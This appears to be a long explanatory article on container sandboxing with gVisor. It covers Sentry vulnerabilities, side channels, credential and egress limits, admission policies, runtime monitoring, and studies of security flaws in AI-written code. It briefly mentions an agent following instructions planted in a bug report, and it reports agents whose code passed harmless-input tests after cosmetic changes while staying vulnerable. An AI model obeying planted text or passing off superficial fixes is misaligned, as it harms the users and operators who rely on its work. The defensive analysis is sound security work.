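Go's memory management normally prevents this kind of error, called a use-after-free. But the Sentry, like any kernel, also allocates memory to the programs it runs, and it has to track that memory itself. Go's protection is therefore weakest in a part of the Sentry that hostile programs use all the time. A similar error with worse consequences came to light in October 2026.

### What an attacker can do with a captured Sentry

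The October flaw is a double-free, in which the Sentry released the same memory twice. An attacker with the ordinary privileges of a container could use it to run their own code in the Sentry. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* reproduces the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. According to that entry, the host's seccomp filter and namespaces, which are meant to contain a compromised Sentry, still confined the process.

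How much gVisor's filter helps depends on how tightly it restricts the Sentry's host calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports measurements made in May on a single Linux server with gVisor's default settings. The filter covered all 30 of the Sentry's threads and allowed 84 host calls, compared with at most 68 in 2019. The Sentry used 41 different calls over a hundred runs of a data-processing script. A filter made for that script could presumably have been much tighter, but gVisor's filter has to suit many kinds of program.

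Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 features that attackers have used to exploit the Linux kernel or escape from containers. A program inside gVisor could reach five of them. They point out that reaching a feature doesn't mean exploiting it, and in gVisor the Sentry's own code may well be what responds. The test is therefore better evidence of what the program can attempt than of what an attacker who already controls the Sentry can attempt.

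For an attacker who controls the Sentry, the important flaws are in the host calls that the filter permits. One candidate is GhostLock, a flaw in the host's futex code that the gVisor project lists as "defended". The thumbnail service can't trigger it directly, because the Sentry handles the service's futex calls. But the Sentry constantly makes its own futex calls to the host. The attacker could reach the flaw from the Sentry only if the filter permits the particular futex operation involved, which is unclear from the project's one-line entry.

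The filter can also contain mistakes. In 2018, it permitted a host call that let attackers rename files on the host. Some companies would want to restrict the Sentry further with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what a program may access. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that runsc discards the AppArmor setting, so operators can't do this without changing gVisor's code.

### Side channels

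An attacker can also get information without breaking out of the sandbox. A side channel leaks it through a physical effect, usually the time an operation takes. Some of the best-known side-channel attacks, such as Spectre, exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they will need the results.

gVisor generally offers no protection against side channels in the hardware. Many of the host kernel's own countermeasures still work for a sandboxed program, so the *Security Model* advises operators to keep the host kernel and firmware up to date. A virtual machine doesn't necessarily do better. For Retbleed, a 2022 processor flaw of this kind, the gVisor project notes that neither gVisor nor a virtual machine would have prevented the leak.

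A container can also time its own file reads to find out whether another container has recently read the same part of a file. This works because Linux keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, to make the next read faster, and containers that start from the same image often share these cached files.

In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether read times in one sandbox can reveal what another sandbox has read. They timed reads of part of a file that was not in the cache, then timed them again after a separate sandbox had read the same part, taking 10,000 measurements for each condition. The reads were generally faster the second time in Docker, in gVisor on both Systrap and KVM, and in some virtual machines. In a test with a WordPress website and its database, the timing was enough to distinguish several user and administrator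 actions.

An attacker running on the same server can learn which parts of shared files another service has read, but not their contents. The researchers used administrator rights to clear the cache between measurements, whereas a real attacker would have to fill the memory or wait for other programs to do so. An attacker inside the thumbnail service could learn roughly what a neighboring container is doing if the two share part of a container image. In the virtual machine tests, the signal largely disappeared when reads bypassed the host's page cache. For gVisor, the simplest precaution is probably to put especially sensitive services on separate servers.

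### The project's record against known vulnerabilities

The gVisor project publishes a list of high-impact vulnerabilities that matter for live Kubernetes systems and marks whether gVisor protects against each one. The list is selective and focuses on flaws in GKE's security bulletins. By early August 2026, it had 109 entries, and the project counted 105 of them (96%) as "defended".

| Year | Entries | Defended | Exception |
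|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | Link-swapping flaw in container set-up |
| 2022 | 17 | 16 | Retbleed, a processor flaw |
| 2023 | 13 | 13 | |
| 2024 | 20 | 19 | Mishandled links in malicious images, for containers with GPUs |
| 2025 | 28 | 28 | |
| 2026, to early August | 25 | 24 | Access to other customers' data on shared NVIDIA GPUs |

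The project patched three of the four exceptions, and the fourth, Retbleed, needed a fix for the processor. None of the four involved a program reaching a flaw in Linux through an ordinary system call. This is good evidence for the first two premises, because the list would probably include examples if gVisor often passed dangerous requests to the host or often repeated Linux's mistakes.

The 96% figure is the share of a selected set of known flaws that gVisor blocks. It doesn't mean that gVisor stops 96% of attacks, or that a service running in it is 96% safe. An attacker who knows that the thumbnail service runs in gVisor won't try the 105 flaws that don't work there. They will look for a flaw in the Sentry, the Gofer or the set-up code, and a list made up mainly of Linux flaws is little help in estimating how many of those exist.

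Many of the entries are also closely related. By a rough count of the descriptions, about 40 of the 109 concern two parts of Linux, the code that schedules network traffic and the code that filters it. Once gVisor keeps programs away from the host's version of that code, each new flaw there counts as another success without testing anything new. Even if the 2025 entries were a random sample of independent flaws, 28 successes out of 28 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

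Another problem is that the 96% doesn't show how many of the flaws a well-configured container would also have stopped. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* includes a typical example from May 1, 2026, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges. Clusters (groups of servers) using GKE Sandbox were unaffected. Ordinary Linux restrictions also protected clusters in GKE's Autopilot mode, as long as customers kept the default settings and did not turn off the seccomp filter or grant a certain network privilege.

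The gVisor project made these judgments itself, some of them in retrospect. The entries for 2016 and 2017 concern flaws from before gVisor was public. Google also wrote the bulletins while it controlled gVisor, so they are not an independent check. Most of the judgments are still easy to believe because gVisor doesn't use the affected Linux code.

Perot and Chen go further and use the record to call gVisor's security "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines. According to the project, a virtual machine would have prevented both GPU exceptions. Two out of 109 is a small difference, especially for a service without a GPU. But the list gives results for virtual machines only where gVisor fell short, so it can't establish that the two are equivalent.

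### When "defended" means contained

Some entries don't involve the kernel. One concerns pickle, a format Python programs use to save data, including machine learning models. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so anyone who can supply the file can run code inside the program. This attack is counted as defended under gVisor.

gVisor does not make pickle files safe to load. The malicious code still runs, and it can read the program's data and use its passwords. "Defended" here means that the attacker doesn't get from the container to the server. The same applies to an entry about curl, a common tool for transferring data, where a flaw could corrupt the memory of a program that uses curl's library. gVisor doesn't repair the library or stop an attacker from taking over the program.

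By this standard, the crafted PDF attack would also count as defended, even if the attacker copied the company's whole customer database. The label is reasonable for a list about container escapes, but someone reading only the percentage could easily think it covers more than escapes.

### Flaws in gVisor itself

The project's own CVE entries are a better place to look for gaps in gVisor's code. There are few of them, partly because gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy is generally to request a CVE only for flaws that have effects beyond the sandbox, don't depend on the attacker controlling the sandbox's configuration, and are specific to gVisor.

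gVisor doesn't normally get a CVE when an attacker becomes root inside the sandbox or when a program crashes its own sandbox by using too much memory. If an operator switches to the host's network code and an attacker exploits a Linux flaw there, the gVisor project treats the flaw as a Linux vulnerability. Under the project's policy, taking over the Sentry is not an escape either, because the attacker still has to get past the Linux restrictions around it.

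These rules suit a project that aims to protect the host, but they leave out faults that would matter to a company running the thumbnail service. The project can also make exceptions by issuing a CVE on request. At least two of the nine entries that stack.watch lists are for flaws that did not, by themselves, let an attacker escape the sandbox.

| Published | Severity (out of 10) | What an attacker could do |
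|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 6.8 | Rename files on the host |
| November 2018 | 9.8 | Overwrite the memory of root's processes, inside the sandbox only |
| December 2018 | not given | Cause a crash with a crafted program |
| May 2024 | 6.5 | Crash the sandbox, given root and permission to mount storage |
| January 2025 | 5.3 | Work out a local network address and an identifier useful for tracking |
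| January 2025 | 5.3 | Predict some values in network traffic |
| March 2025 | 7.8 | Read restricted files, because runsc started with too many privileges |
| September 2026 | 8.8 | Run code as root on the host |
| October 2026 | 8.5 | Run code in the Sentry |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws threaten the host. The memory bug that justi.cz described scored highest, at 9.8, but could not get an attacker out of the sandbox. The September 2026 flaw scored lower, although it is the only one of the nine that let an attacker run code on the host.

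That flaw was in the Gofer, which opened a host device that should have been out of the sandbox's reach. Attackers could exploit it only on servers with a certain optional Linux feature, and only if they could deploy their own container image. Under those conditions, they needed only this flaw and did not have to take over the Sentry. The two-barrier argument doesn't apply to a mistake like this because the Gofer sits outside the Sentry.

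An outsider with a crafted PDF could not have used this attack, since they don't choose the image. But a malicious change that passed review might have prepared the image for them. The company can reduce this risk by reading the code that goes into the image and checking the finished image for unexpected device files before deploying it.

gVisor has had only nine CVEs in eight years, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to careful engineering and how much to the narrow rules or a lack of people looking. Two serious flaws within about two weeks, after years of mostly minor ones, could be a coincidence. Or researchers may have started to examine gVisor more closely, perhaps with AI tools, in which case more flaws will follow.

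### Twice as many flaws to patch

By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

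Most of these flaws are in software unrelated to Linux or gVisor. But the gVisor project's list is growing too. It had 25 entries for 2026 by early August, a pace of about 42 for the year, compared with 28 in 2025.

A company can't install every fix on the day it appears. Updating the host kernel usually means restarting the server, and the company first has to move its services elsewhere and check that they still work. Until the company installs the fix, anyone who knows about the flaw can try to use it. With gVisor, the company can often wait longer to update, because an attacker inside the thumbnail service can't reach most of the affected code.

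Delaying kernel patches is still risky. A company that leaves old kernel flaws unpatched because gVisor blocks them is relying on the Sentry alone. A flaw in a host call that the Sentry is allowed to make becomes much more dangerous if the attacker can also exploit a flaw in the Sentry, like the one from October. System containers that run outside gVisor don't have the Sentry's protection at all.

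gVisor needs updates of its own, and CVE announcements are a bad signal for when to install them. The project fixed the October flaw in a release dated August 31, but the CVE appeared 39 days later. The entry *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) came out about a year after the version that fixed the flaw, which dates from March 2024. Companies that install new releases on a regular schedule had the fix in both cases before the flaw entered the catalog.

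Updating gVisor doesn't require restarting the whole server, but sandboxes that are already running keep the old version. A sandbox for a ten-line script disappears within minutes, and the next one starts with the new Sentry. The thumbnail service, however, might run on the old Sentry for months. The company therefore has to restart its long-running services after each gVisor security update, even if nobody has merged a change to them.

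## What sandboxed code is still allowed to do

The thumbnail service can still use everything the company has given it, even when gVisor is fully patched. gVisor isolates the program to keep it from breaking into the server or neighboring programs. The company itself has to set the permissions that determine which files, networks and passwords the program can use without breaking into anything.

Under gVisor's security model, a sandboxed program may do most of what it could do in an ordinary container, such as reading and writing its own files and opening network connections. A program with enough privileges can also change the system time or kernel settings, but this changes only gVisor's versions of them, not the host's.

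### How an attacker copies the database

Suppose the attacker has taken over the thumbnail service with the crafted PDF and wants the company's customer records:

1. The attacker's code reads the database password from the service's own memory. This takes no system call.
2. It uses the password to request the whole customer table from the database, over the kind of connection the service opens every day.
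3. The rows arrive, and the code reads them.
4. It connects to the attacker's server and sends the rows there.

The attacker never leaves the sandbox. In steps 2 to 4, the Sentry runs the same code as when the service saves a thumbnail's location. It checks that the connection is open, and netstack puts the bytes into packets. Neither has any information about which database queries are normal for this service. If the service encrypts its database traffic, the Sentry handles the query only in encrypted form. gVisor could stop this only by refusing operations that the service needs.

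According to Narasimha, serious harm from an AI agent usually requires three things together: input from strangers, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The same reasoning applies to the thumbnail service, which has all three. Removing any one of them greatly limits the damage.

### Splitting the service

The gVisor project recommends separate sandboxes for different customers' workloads. The thumbnail service instead decodes every customer's PDFs in one process. An attacker who controls that process can read other customers' documents as they arrive.

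The company could split the service into two programs, a converter and a recorder. A converter takes one PDF, returns one picture and exits. It has no password and can connect only to the recorder. The recorder accepts uploads, passes them to converters and updates the database, but never decodes a PDF. A crafted PDF then gives the attacker control of a converter that holds only the attacker's document.

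Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and gVisor runs all the containers of a pod in one sandbox with one Sentry. The converter and the recorder therefore need separate pods. To get a new sandbox for each document, the company has to replace the converter's pod each time, which adds start-up time. Running one converter per customer would reduce that delay, but each customer's documents would share a sandbox.

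An attacker who controls the converter can still make it return any bytes. The recorder should accept only pictures of a fixed size in a simple format, because a malformed picture could exploit a bug in the next program that opens it. Separating the converter from the recorder also fails if the malicious code is in the recorder, perhaps because an agent followed instructions planted in a bug report. But the recorder might be a few hundred lines long, so a reviewer can realistically read all of it, unlike the image library.

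### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The recorder needs a database login, and so does the original service if the company decides not to split it. This login should be able to add thumbnail locations to one table and do nothing else. An attacker who steals it can then add false locations but can't read the customer table. Restricting the login this way doesn't depend on gVisor and is probably the most valuable change in the example.

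Short-lived credentials also help, because a copied password soon stops working if the login expires after an hour. But an attacker who still controls the service can read the new password when it arrives, so expiry mainly protects against people who have lost their access or who found the password in an old log.

Operators can easily lose track of where passwords are stored. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 API keys (passwords for online services) in one agent's shell settings, and any process on another agent's machine could read the file with all of that agent's credentials. Maiti's remedy is a proxy, a separate container that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never has a key to leak.

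These agents act live, but a merged service can use a proxy in the same way. An attacker who controls the service can't copy the key, but can send requests through the proxy for as long as they keep control. The proxy can limit the number and size of those requests. Maiti places the proxy in the same pod as the agent, so under gVisor both depend on the same Sentry. A separate pod is safer in case an attacker takes over the Sentry.

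By default, Kubernetes also places a service-account token in every pod, which lets programs send requests to the cluster's control system, the Kubernetes API. The default token usually permits very little, but administrators sometimes grant it more. With a powerful enough token, an attacker could start a new container outside gVisor with full access to the server, without needing a kernel flaw. The thumbnail service, like many others, doesn't use the API, so the company can turn the token off. The attacker can still use any other credentials the service can reach.

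### Limits on outgoing connections

An egress allowlist restricts network traffic leaving the sandbox to named destinations. If the thumbnail service can reach only its database, step 4 of the theft fails. The host or the cluster's network software has to enforce the list. gVisor's documentation advises operators to set network rules at the container level, where code in the sandbox can't change them.

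The attacker may still get the data out through a permitted route. In this example, the attacker is also a customer, so they could make the service draw the stolen records into a thumbnail and then view it on the company's website. An allowlist makes the theft slower and more awkward, but the narrow database login prevents it.

Stolen data could also leave through an allowed destination. Maiti's list for research and development agents includes GitHub's API, where anyone can open an account. An attacker who can send their own requests to the API could upload the data to their own project.

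Sandboxed code can also leak data through name lookups. Narasimha's sample policy lets an agent contact only a short list of servers but look up any name. An attacker can put a piece of stolen data into a made-up name under a domain they own, and the lookup sends it to their name server. This is slow, but fast enough to steal a few passwords. The policy should permit lookups only for the names of the listed servers.

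The thumbnail service can avoid lookups if its database has a fixed address. Services that contact outside companies usually have to list names, because the addresses behind them change. Support for filtering by name varies. According to Narasimha, Amazon's standard Kubernetes network plugin can't do it. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft's is a paid extra that may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod.

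### Files, memory and processor time

These limits mostly protect the server and the other services on it:

| Control | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file system | Changing the service's program files or hiding a tool among them | Files in a scratch directory, and code that runs only in memory |
| Memory limit | An oversized plan using up the whole server's memory | The service itself still fails, and the customer can upload the plan again |
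| CPU limit | Slowing down the neighbors, for example by mining cryptocurrency | Mining within the limit, and slow thumbnails |
| Process limit | Starting processes until the server can't start any more | The service reaching its own limit and failing |
| Disk limit | Filling the server's disk with temporary files | Filling the service's own allowance |

gVisor relies on the host kernel to limit CPU, memory and the number of processes through cgroups, a Linux feature that caps the resources a group of processes can use. It has no separate defense against a program that uses up the machine's resources.

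Tenable's *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads* warns that on GKE Sandbox, CPU and memory limits take effect only if every container in the pod sets both. An operator could therefore set limits on the thumbnail service and not realize that a helper container without limits keeps them from taking effect. Some of Tenable's list may be out of date, but setting limits on every container is easy enough to do anyway.

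The process limit needs a separate test. Operators normally set it for a whole server, not in the file that describes the service. The host also counts the processes and threads that gVisor creates, which don't match the Sentry's process table, so a limit that suits an ordinary container may be wrong for gVisor.

### Build jobs

Build jobs need their own limits. If someone has put malicious code in the image library, its installation script can try to steal the company's publishing credentials during the build, before the new version of the thumbnail service starts.

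*GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, covers agents' pull requests before they are merged. It warns that code in an ordinary build container could steal credentials from the metadata server, which provides information and login tokens to programs on a cloud machine. gVisor alone doesn't prevent this, because a request to the metadata server is normal network traffic, so the tutorial adds network rules that block the code from reaching it. Builds after the merge need the same rules, and an attack there could do more damage because those builds produce the image that the company deploys.

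The company can also split the build into two jobs to keep the publishing key away from the poisoned script. The first job downloads the libraries and compiles the code, with no credentials and network access only to a package server. The second signs and publishes the result, and runs no third-party code.

Sandboxed code can still change what it builds. If the script adds a back door to the thumbnail service, the publishing job will sign the altered image with the company's real key. gVisor can't prevent this, because the compile job's purpose is to write the output.

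For the same reason, a build can't have a completely read-only file system, but the company can make the source code read-only and provide one writable directory for the output. Each build should start in a new sandbox. If builds share a cache of downloaded files, a malicious script in one build can use it to tamper with the next.

### A sample configuration

In Kubernetes, a RuntimeClass object links a name to a container runtime, and a pod selects gVisor by that name. gVisor's *Containerd Quick Start* gives the basic set-up. The example below adds the controls for the version of the thumbnail service that the company has not split, and leaves out the database login.

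```yaml
# Only administrators should be able to edit this object.
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc          # containerd's settings link this name to gVisor
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: thumbnails
  namespace: customer-files
  labels: {app: thumbnails}
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor             # without this line: ordinary container
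  automountServiceAccountToken: false  # no credential for the Kubernetes API
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 300Mi}       # scratch space for temporary files
  containers:
  - name: thumbnails
    image: registry.example/thumbnails@sha256:<digest>   # one exact build
    volumeMounts: [{name: work, mountPath: /tmp}]
    resources:
      limits: {memory: 800Mi, cpu: "2"}
    securityContext:
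      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      runAsNonRoot: true
      capabilities: {drop: [ALL]}      # no special Linux privileges
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: thumbnails, namespace: customer-files}
spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: thumbnails}}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to: [{ipBlock: {cidr: 10.0.8.15/32}}]   # the database and nothing else
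    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 5432}]
```

The line that selects gVisor is the one most worth protecting. If it contains a typo, the pod doesn't start, and someone will notice. If the line is missing, Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* explains, the pod starts with the default runtime, which on most servers means an ordinary container. The thumbnail service would still work, and nobody would get an error message. An agent rewriting the configuration file could easily drop the line by accident.

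### Rejecting workloads that omit gVisor

An admission rule closes this gap. Kubernetes checks each request to create or change an object against such rules before carrying it out. Google already applies one to Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes add-on for running agent-generated code. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* states that the cluster rejects these workloads unless they select gVisor and turn off the automatic service-account token. The open-source project's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* describes a similar rule, but it covers only the project's own "Sandbox" objects. The thumbnail service is an ordinary pod, so the company needs its own rule.

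In Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a policy contains the condition, a binding determines where it applies, and a separate object can supply data, in this case the list of exceptions.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata: {name: require-gvisor}
spec:
  paramKind: {apiVersion: v1, kind: ConfigMap}    # the list of exceptions
  matchConstraints:
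    resourceRules:
    - {apiGroups: [""], apiVersions: [v1], resources: [pods], operations: [CREATE]}
  validations:
  - message: "Select gVisor or request an exception."
    expression: >-
      (has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor') ||
      (has(params.data) && request.namespace in params.data)
  auditAnnotations:                # copies the exception into the audit log
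  - key: exception
    valueExpression: >-
      has(params.data) && request.namespace in params.data ?
      params.data[request.namespace] : ''
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata: {name: require-gvisor}
spec:
  policyName: require-gvisor
  validationActions: [Deny]
  paramRef:
    name: gvisor-exceptions
    namespace: security
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny  # no list, no new pods
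  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:             # Kubernetes' own components are exempt
      matchExpressions:
      - {key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name, operator: NotIn, values: [kube-system]}
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: ConfigMap
metadata: {name: gvisor-exceptions, namespace: security}
data:
  video-encoding: "ticket 412, media team, expires 2027-01-31"
```

The exceptions apply to Kubernetes namespaces (named groups of workloads, unrelated to Linux namespaces). Exempting pods by label would be less secure, because anyone who can deploy a pod can label it. A service with an exception, for example because it can't run in gVisor, should have its own namespace so that the exception covers no other service.

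Kubernetes doesn't enforce the expiry date in the example, because the data it gives these rules doesn't include the current date. The company therefore needs a small scheduled job that deletes expired entries. Deleting an entry doesn't affect pods already running, because the rule checks a pod only when it is created. The job also has to restart the exempt services, after warning their owners, or they could keep running outside gVisor for months.

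A company with many existing services can start with the actions "Warn" and "Audit", which report violations without blocking anything, and switch to "Deny" once the reports stop. The rule also covers build jobs that run as pods in the cluster, but not builds that run elsewhere, such as on GitHub's machines.

Anyone who can edit the exceptions can still exempt their own service, and anyone who can edit the RuntimeClass can point the name "gvisor" to a different runtime. Kubernetes recommends letting only cluster administrators change RuntimeClasses.

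### Watching the program while it runs

gVisor can report what a sandboxed program is doing. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points, places in gVisor's code that produce an event when the program makes a system call or when a container starts, for example. gVisor sends these events to a monitoring process outside the sandbox, and one such process can serve many sandboxes.

gVisor's *seccheck* (2025) counts 973 trace points, with separate ones for the start and end of a system call. Operators choose which to turn on. An event for opening a file can include the full path. When the service starts another program, the event can include a hash of that program's file, a kind of fingerprint that the company could compare with the files in the image it built.

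*Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) gives the example of a web server that normally runs programs from one directory, reads from two others and creates temporary files. An attacker takes over the server, saves a script among the temporary files and makes it executable. The server never does this in normal operation, so the monitor alerts the security team and can also kill the container.

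This kind of monitoring works better for merged services than for agents' throwaway scripts, because a merged service such as the thumbnail service does much the same thing every day. But each merge can change what is normal. If a new version of the image library starts a helper program, the monitor will raise false alarms until someone updates its rules.

The database theft is harder to catch than Voznika's script. Reading the password from memory produces no event, and the query and its answer produce the same kinds of events as ordinary database work. The monitor can collect the contents of reads and writes, with some slowdown, but encryption would make them useless. The connection to the attacker's server would look unusual, but an egress allowlist would have blocked it.

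The sample settings in Upwind's *gvisor support*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, cover only new processes and newly started programs, so they would miss all four steps of the theft. The database's own log is a better place to look because it would show that a login that normally adds one row at a time had requested the whole customer table.

Even a good alert may come too late. According to the project's description of the gVisor protocol, gVisor sends events without waiting for a reply, and after an initial handshake the monitor only receives them, so it can't block a system call over this connection. To stop the service, the monitor has to get the container killed some other way, and the attacker's code keeps running until that happens. If the table holds 200,000 customers at 500 bytes each, a server with a one-gigabit connection can send all of it in under a second.

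Events can also go missing. If the monitor doesn't respond, gVisor retries a set number of times and then drops the event. More retries mean fewer gaps but can slow the service down considerably. Monitoring that begins after the service has started misses earlier events, so the company should turn it on when it creates the sandbox. One optional setting lets the container start even if gVisor can't reach the monitor, which keeps the service available but unmonitored. The monitor must also treat every event as untrusted, because an attacker who controls the Sentry can forge them.

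Ordinary security monitors are little help here because most watch the host kernel, which the thumbnail service's system calls never reach. InfoQ's *Open-Source Threat Detection Tool Falco Adds Support for Google gVisor* (2022) explains that this kept Falco, a widely used monitor, from observing gVisor sandboxes until it was updated to read gVisor's events.

Version 0.44.0 of Falco (2026), released on May 26, removed that support. The Falco developers had found that few people used it, gVisor's events lacked some of the information Falco needs, and the code was a burden to maintain. Voznika's post still recommends Falco, which now works with gVisor only in older versions. The same release added a rule that detects network tools started by installation scripts in JavaScript packages. This rule would be very useful for build jobs, but Falco can no longer observe those scripts in gVisor. A company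 can instead buy a product such as Upwind's or write its own monitor from the gVisor project's examples.

Narasimha suggests a host-level rule for agents' sandboxes that kills any process trying to open a service-account token. Under gVisor, the host kernel receives only gVisor's own requests to open files, so the rule might miss the attempt or kill the whole sandbox. Narasimha reports no tests of the rule, and a company should test it before relying on it.

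Killing the container doesn't end the attack, because Kubernetes normally starts a replacement with the same flaw and the same password, and the attacker can upload the PDF again. For a compromised agent, Narasimha recommends a rehearsed shutdown that revokes its credentials, cuts off its network access and scales it to zero running copies. The thumbnail service needs a similar procedure that revokes the database password first, because a stolen password keeps working after the service stops.

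## How the sandbox and pre-merge review work together

Revoking the stolen password doesn't fix the flaw in the thumbnail service that let the attacker in. gVisor can't fix it either, so someone has to find the faulty code and merge a fix. Pre-merge review is supposed to find such flaws before they put any customer's data at risk. How many flaws the sandbox has to contain depends on how often agents write flawed code and how often reviewers miss it.

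### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Published estimates run from about 3% to about half, mostly because researchers count different things.

The high figures come from laboratory tests on code that nobody reviewed or merged. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark that runs automated attacks against web application backends written by AI models. Roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were exploitable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another test, in which 45% of the samples failed. Researchers choose tasks for these tests where security mistakes are easy to make, so the results are weak evidence of how often everyday changes are vulnerable.

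The low figure comes from real projects. For *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines in the 8,933 that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as large as the others. A match may not be a real flaw, and the search misses flaws that depend on context.

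A larger count of patterns gave the opposite result. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) used Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to compare Python code written by people and by AI models. Semgrep flagged command injection 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code. Command injection lets an attacker insert their own commands into one that the program passes to the operating system. Both sets of code had 45 distinct types of weakness, so ChatGPT mostly repeated familiar mistakes. Kraishan's agents may have looked better because people gave them small, well-defined tasks in established projects.

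All these figures describe models that companies have since replaced. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where the original code once had a memory flaw, removed that code, and asked an agent to fill the gap. Each agent tried every task ten times, five with safe versions of similar code elsewhere in the project and five with unsafe versions. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

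The effect was much weaker when the existing code had no connection to the task. In 96 tasks where agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones, the gap between safe and unsafe existing code averaged 7.8 points. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but didn't close it. The flaw rate of AI-written code therefore probably varies with the codebase, and a company with a messy old codebase should expect a higher rate than a company with a clean one, even if both use the same agent.

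*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes by agents and found a few recurring weaknesses: injection, path traversal (which lets a user request files outside the intended folder) and search patterns that take extremely long to run on certain inputs. None of these involves attacking the kernel. If the thumbnail service had a path traversal flaw, gVisor would keep the attacker away from the host's files, but the attacker could still read other customers' PDFs in /uploads.

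### What each kind of review catches

Human reviewers can judge whether a change should be made at all. For example, a reviewer may ask why a thumbnail service needs the customer table. The answer depends on what the company wants, which often isn't recorded in the code.

Reviewers seldom discuss security, though. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects, which found that under 1% concerned security defects. This alone doesn't prove that reviewers miss much, since most changes have no security flaw to discuss. *SeRe* (2026) cites more direct evidence that reviewers often overlook injection into database queries. It also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that projects with more thorough review had fewer vulnerabilities, but that the number of reviewers made little difference. None of this work gives the share of flaws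 that people catch in agents' code, the figure a company would most want.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as reviewers on 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model had the project's full code but no hint about the flaw, and it got credit only if it explained the actual cause. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%.

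All 265 changes had already been merged, so whatever review the projects did had failed every time. The AI reviewers caught many flaws that the existing process had missed, which is a good argument for adding AI reviewers to that process. Many of the changes were probably written by people, so the rates may differ for code written by agents.

AI review has improved quickly since September 2025, when *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed serious flaws and commented mainly on style and spelling. But a plausible comment can still be wrong. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. A developer who fixes only what the comment describes will leave the flaw in place.

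An agent can also review its own work with some success. Sun and colleagues asked agents to check insecure code the agents had just written, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a similar experiment, *Broken by Default* (2026) reports 70 out of 89 (79%). A separate review step is therefore worth having even if the same model writes and reviews the code. Both results cover only flawed code, so they don't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms on good code.

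Static analysis checks every line for known patterns, but it does poorly on flaws that fit no pattern. *Broken by Default* also ran CodeQL, a widely used tool, on 90 AI-written programs whose flaws the researchers had proved mathematically, and CodeQL found none of the flaws. *SeRe* cites a study in which combining several tools caught more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the combination's warnings were irrelevant.

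Tests show only that a program handles the inputs someone thought to test. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on security-related Python tasks. Of 1,030 runs, 170 produced code that passed its functional checks but was still vulnerable. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built an operating system command from a user's input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so the results are no guide to today's rate. But passing tests that use only harmless inputs doesn't show that code is secure, even if a better model wrote it.

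### What reviewers can't see in a diff

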